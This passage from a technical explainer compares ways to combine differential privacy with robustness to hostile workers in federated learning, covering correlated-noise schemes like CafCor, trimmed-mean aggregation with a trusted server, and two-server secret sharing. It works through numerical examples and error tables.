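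For gradients, Cheu and colleagues give a protocol that limits the damage from m hostile workers out of n to about m/(εn). The usual Gaussian noise allows far more. Take a million workers, a model with 69 parameters, ε = 0.5 and updates clipped to length C. An honest update has a length of about 161C after noise is added, so the servers have to accept updates of that length. If 1% of the workers send vectors of length 161C in the same direction, they shift the average by 1.6C, which is longer than any average of clipped updates. Cheu and colleagues' protocol would limit the shift to about 0.02C, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With Gaussian noise, adding workers while the hostile share stays the same reduces the honest noise in the average in proportion to 1/√n, but doesn't reduce the shift.

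Cheu and colleagues recommend either checking that workers draw their randomness correctly or replacing local differential privacy with secure multiparty computation or shuffling. In shuffling, an intermediary mixes the messages so that nobody knows who sent which.

### Noise that cancels between workers

Between these extremes, workers can add noise that hides each update but mostly cancels in the sum. In CafCor (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025), every pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed before training. Both generate the same noise from it, and one adds it while the other subtracts it. Each worker also adds a little independent noise.

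For example, workers 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 3, 5 and 2. Workers 1 and 2 share noise of 40, workers 1 and 3 share noise of −25, and workers 2 and 3 share noise of 10. The workers' independent noise is 1, −2 and 0, respectively.

- Worker 1 sends 3 + 40 − 25 + 1 = 19.
- Worker 2 sends 5 − 40 + 10 − 2 = −27.
- Worker 3 sends 2 + 25 − 10 + 0 = 17.

The sum is 9, the true total of 10 plus the independent noise of −1. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the same way, but they are so large that the server learns nothing from a single message. CafCor's noise is about as large as LDP requires, so the server can still compare the messages and look for attackers.

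To do that, the server repeatedly finds the direction in which the messages vary most and reduces the weight of the messages that contribute most to that variance. It then uses the weighted average from the step with the smallest variance. Unlike SMEA, this runs in a reasonable time. But the noise that an honest worker shares with a hostile one may not cancel, because the hostile worker can send anything and the server may discard its message. The squared error therefore grows to about f + 1 times what it would be with a trusted server and no attackers.

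The privacy guarantee depends on the seeds staying secret. CafCor can allow for hostile workers who give their seeds to the server, but this requires workers to add some independent noise. If all workers gave up their seeds, only the independent noise would remain, which with 100 workers is about a tenth of what LDP requires. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* describes how an attacker who knows an honest worker's seed can reconstruct that worker's noise, subtract it and identify the true gradient with certainty.

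In the 2025 experiments, 100 workers trained an image classifier with 431,080 parameters for 30 steps. The guarantee covered each worker's whole dataset, with δ = 10⁻⁴. With 5 hostile workers who kept their seeds secret, the accuracy was:

| Dataset | ε | CafCor |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.8 | 83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.6 | 72% |

These figures equal those of ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. Accuracy under LDP barely exceeded 30%. When the hostile workers gave the server their seeds, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8%. With 10 hostile workers (ε = 26.4 on MNIST), CafCor did slightly worse than training with a trusted server and no attackers, but far better than LDP.

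However, the privacy is very weak. At ε = 26.4, the definition allows an output to be about 290 billion times as likely with one worker's data as without it. The experiments therefore show that correlated noise is much better than independent noise at the same ε, but not that 100 workers can train a model of this size with meaningful protection for each worker.

### What a trusted server could achieve

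Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, worked out how much of this loss is unavoidable if workers do trust the server. They prove that, apart from the loss of the hostile workers' data, the unavoidable increase in the privacy part of the squared error is only a factor of about 1 + f/n. With f = 10 hostile workers among n = 100, that is a 10% increase.

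ByzULDP, the algorithm of Xiang and colleagues, applies the trimmed mean to the exact updates and then adds noise. This works because one worker can change a trimmed mean only slightly, though it can greatly change Krum's choice. With 1,000 workers and 250 values trimmed at each end, each remaining value counts for 1/500 of the result instead of 1/1,000, so the server needs about twice as much noise as it would for a plain average. The server also averages its noisy results over successive rounds so that the noise partly cancels. Xiang and colleagues show that their convergence guarantee fails without this averaging.

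The table compares squared errors for 100 workers, 10 of them hostile, relative to the error with a trusted server and no attackers. It leaves out constants and the error caused by differences between workers' data, and assumes more parameters than workers.

| Who adds the noise | Robust rule | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, after the rule | Trimmed mean | 1.1 |
| Workers, correlated noise | CafCor's filter | 11 |
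| Workers, independent noise (LDP) | CafCor's filter | 100 |
| Workers, correlated noise | Trimmed mean | 1,000 |

The same trimmed mean is close to ideal when it runs before the noise and the worst choice when it runs after.

Xiang and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 workers, 250 of them hostile. Each worker held images from only two of the ten classes. Of the robust rules tested in ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and a clipping-based rule reached useful accuracy once the server added noise, and the trimmed mean did best. CafCor was also less accurate, as the bounds predict, but it doesn't need a trusted server.

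### What two servers change

Two servers can replace the trusted server because they can check the exact updates on secret shares and add noise only to the total. Noise in individual updates then no longer hides attacks, and the average is only √2 times as noisy as with a trusted server, compared with ten times under LDP with 100 workers. In *Giskard* (2026), several parties instead generate the noise jointly under secret sharing, and the protocol limits each hostile party's contribution to a fixed range.

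ByzULDP's trimmed mean would take a lot of communication to run this way, because the servers have to sort the hidden values for every parameter. By the earlier estimate, sorting the values from 100 workers takes about 3 GB of traffic per round for 10,000 parameters and nearly 400 GB for 1.2 million. A norm bound avoids both the sorting and the extra noise, but it limits only the length of hostile updates and not their direction.

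In exchange, workers have to trust that the servers don't collude. Colluding servers can read the individual updates, so noise in the total gives no protection against them. Under LDP, they would see only noisy updates.

### When LDP is worth adding

A worker can have both kinds of protection only if it adds the noise to its update before splitting it into shares. Sharing the noise as a separate vector keeps the norm check exact but does not protect against colluding servers, because they can reconstruct the update without the noise. Adding the noise before sharing protects against collusion, but it also weakens the robust rule.

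Splitting the noise among the workers can be a reasonable compromise when there are few workers and the model is small. If each of 100 workers adds noise of 1.94C to its update, the total has noise of 19.4C, which gives ε = 0.5 for one round against anyone who sees only the total. If the servers collude, they see single updates with noise of 1.94C, and the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives ε of about 4.5, which is weak but far better than no protection. For a model with 69 parameters, the noise on an update has a length of 16C, so the norm bound has to be about 16 times looser. With 1.2 million parameters, the bound would be over 2,000 times looser and would stop almost nothing. With 10,000 workers, each would add noise of only 0.19C, which would barely protect a single update.

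LDP is most promising for a consortium when it protects single records. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model with 10,000 parameters, and each averages clipped gradients over 1,000 patients. For ε = 0.5 per round, each hospital adds noise of only 0.019C per coordinate, and the noise in the average has a length of about 0.4C. This noise gives patients some protection even if the servers' operators collude or a court orders both to hand over their shares. The servers could still learn what a hospital's patients have in common.

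Google and Apple have used LDP to collect statistics from very large numbers of users, where its extra √n factor of noise is tolerable because the noise in an average over millions of people is still small. But attackers can most easily register many fake devices on an open service, and Cheu and colleagues' results make strong LDP a poor choice there unless something limits false messages. The table at the start of this section nearly rules out LDP for large models when each worker's whole dataset must be protected. Operators who don't trust two servers not to collude would do better to add a third independent server, or to combine the shares with correlated noise, than to have every worker add the full LDP noise.
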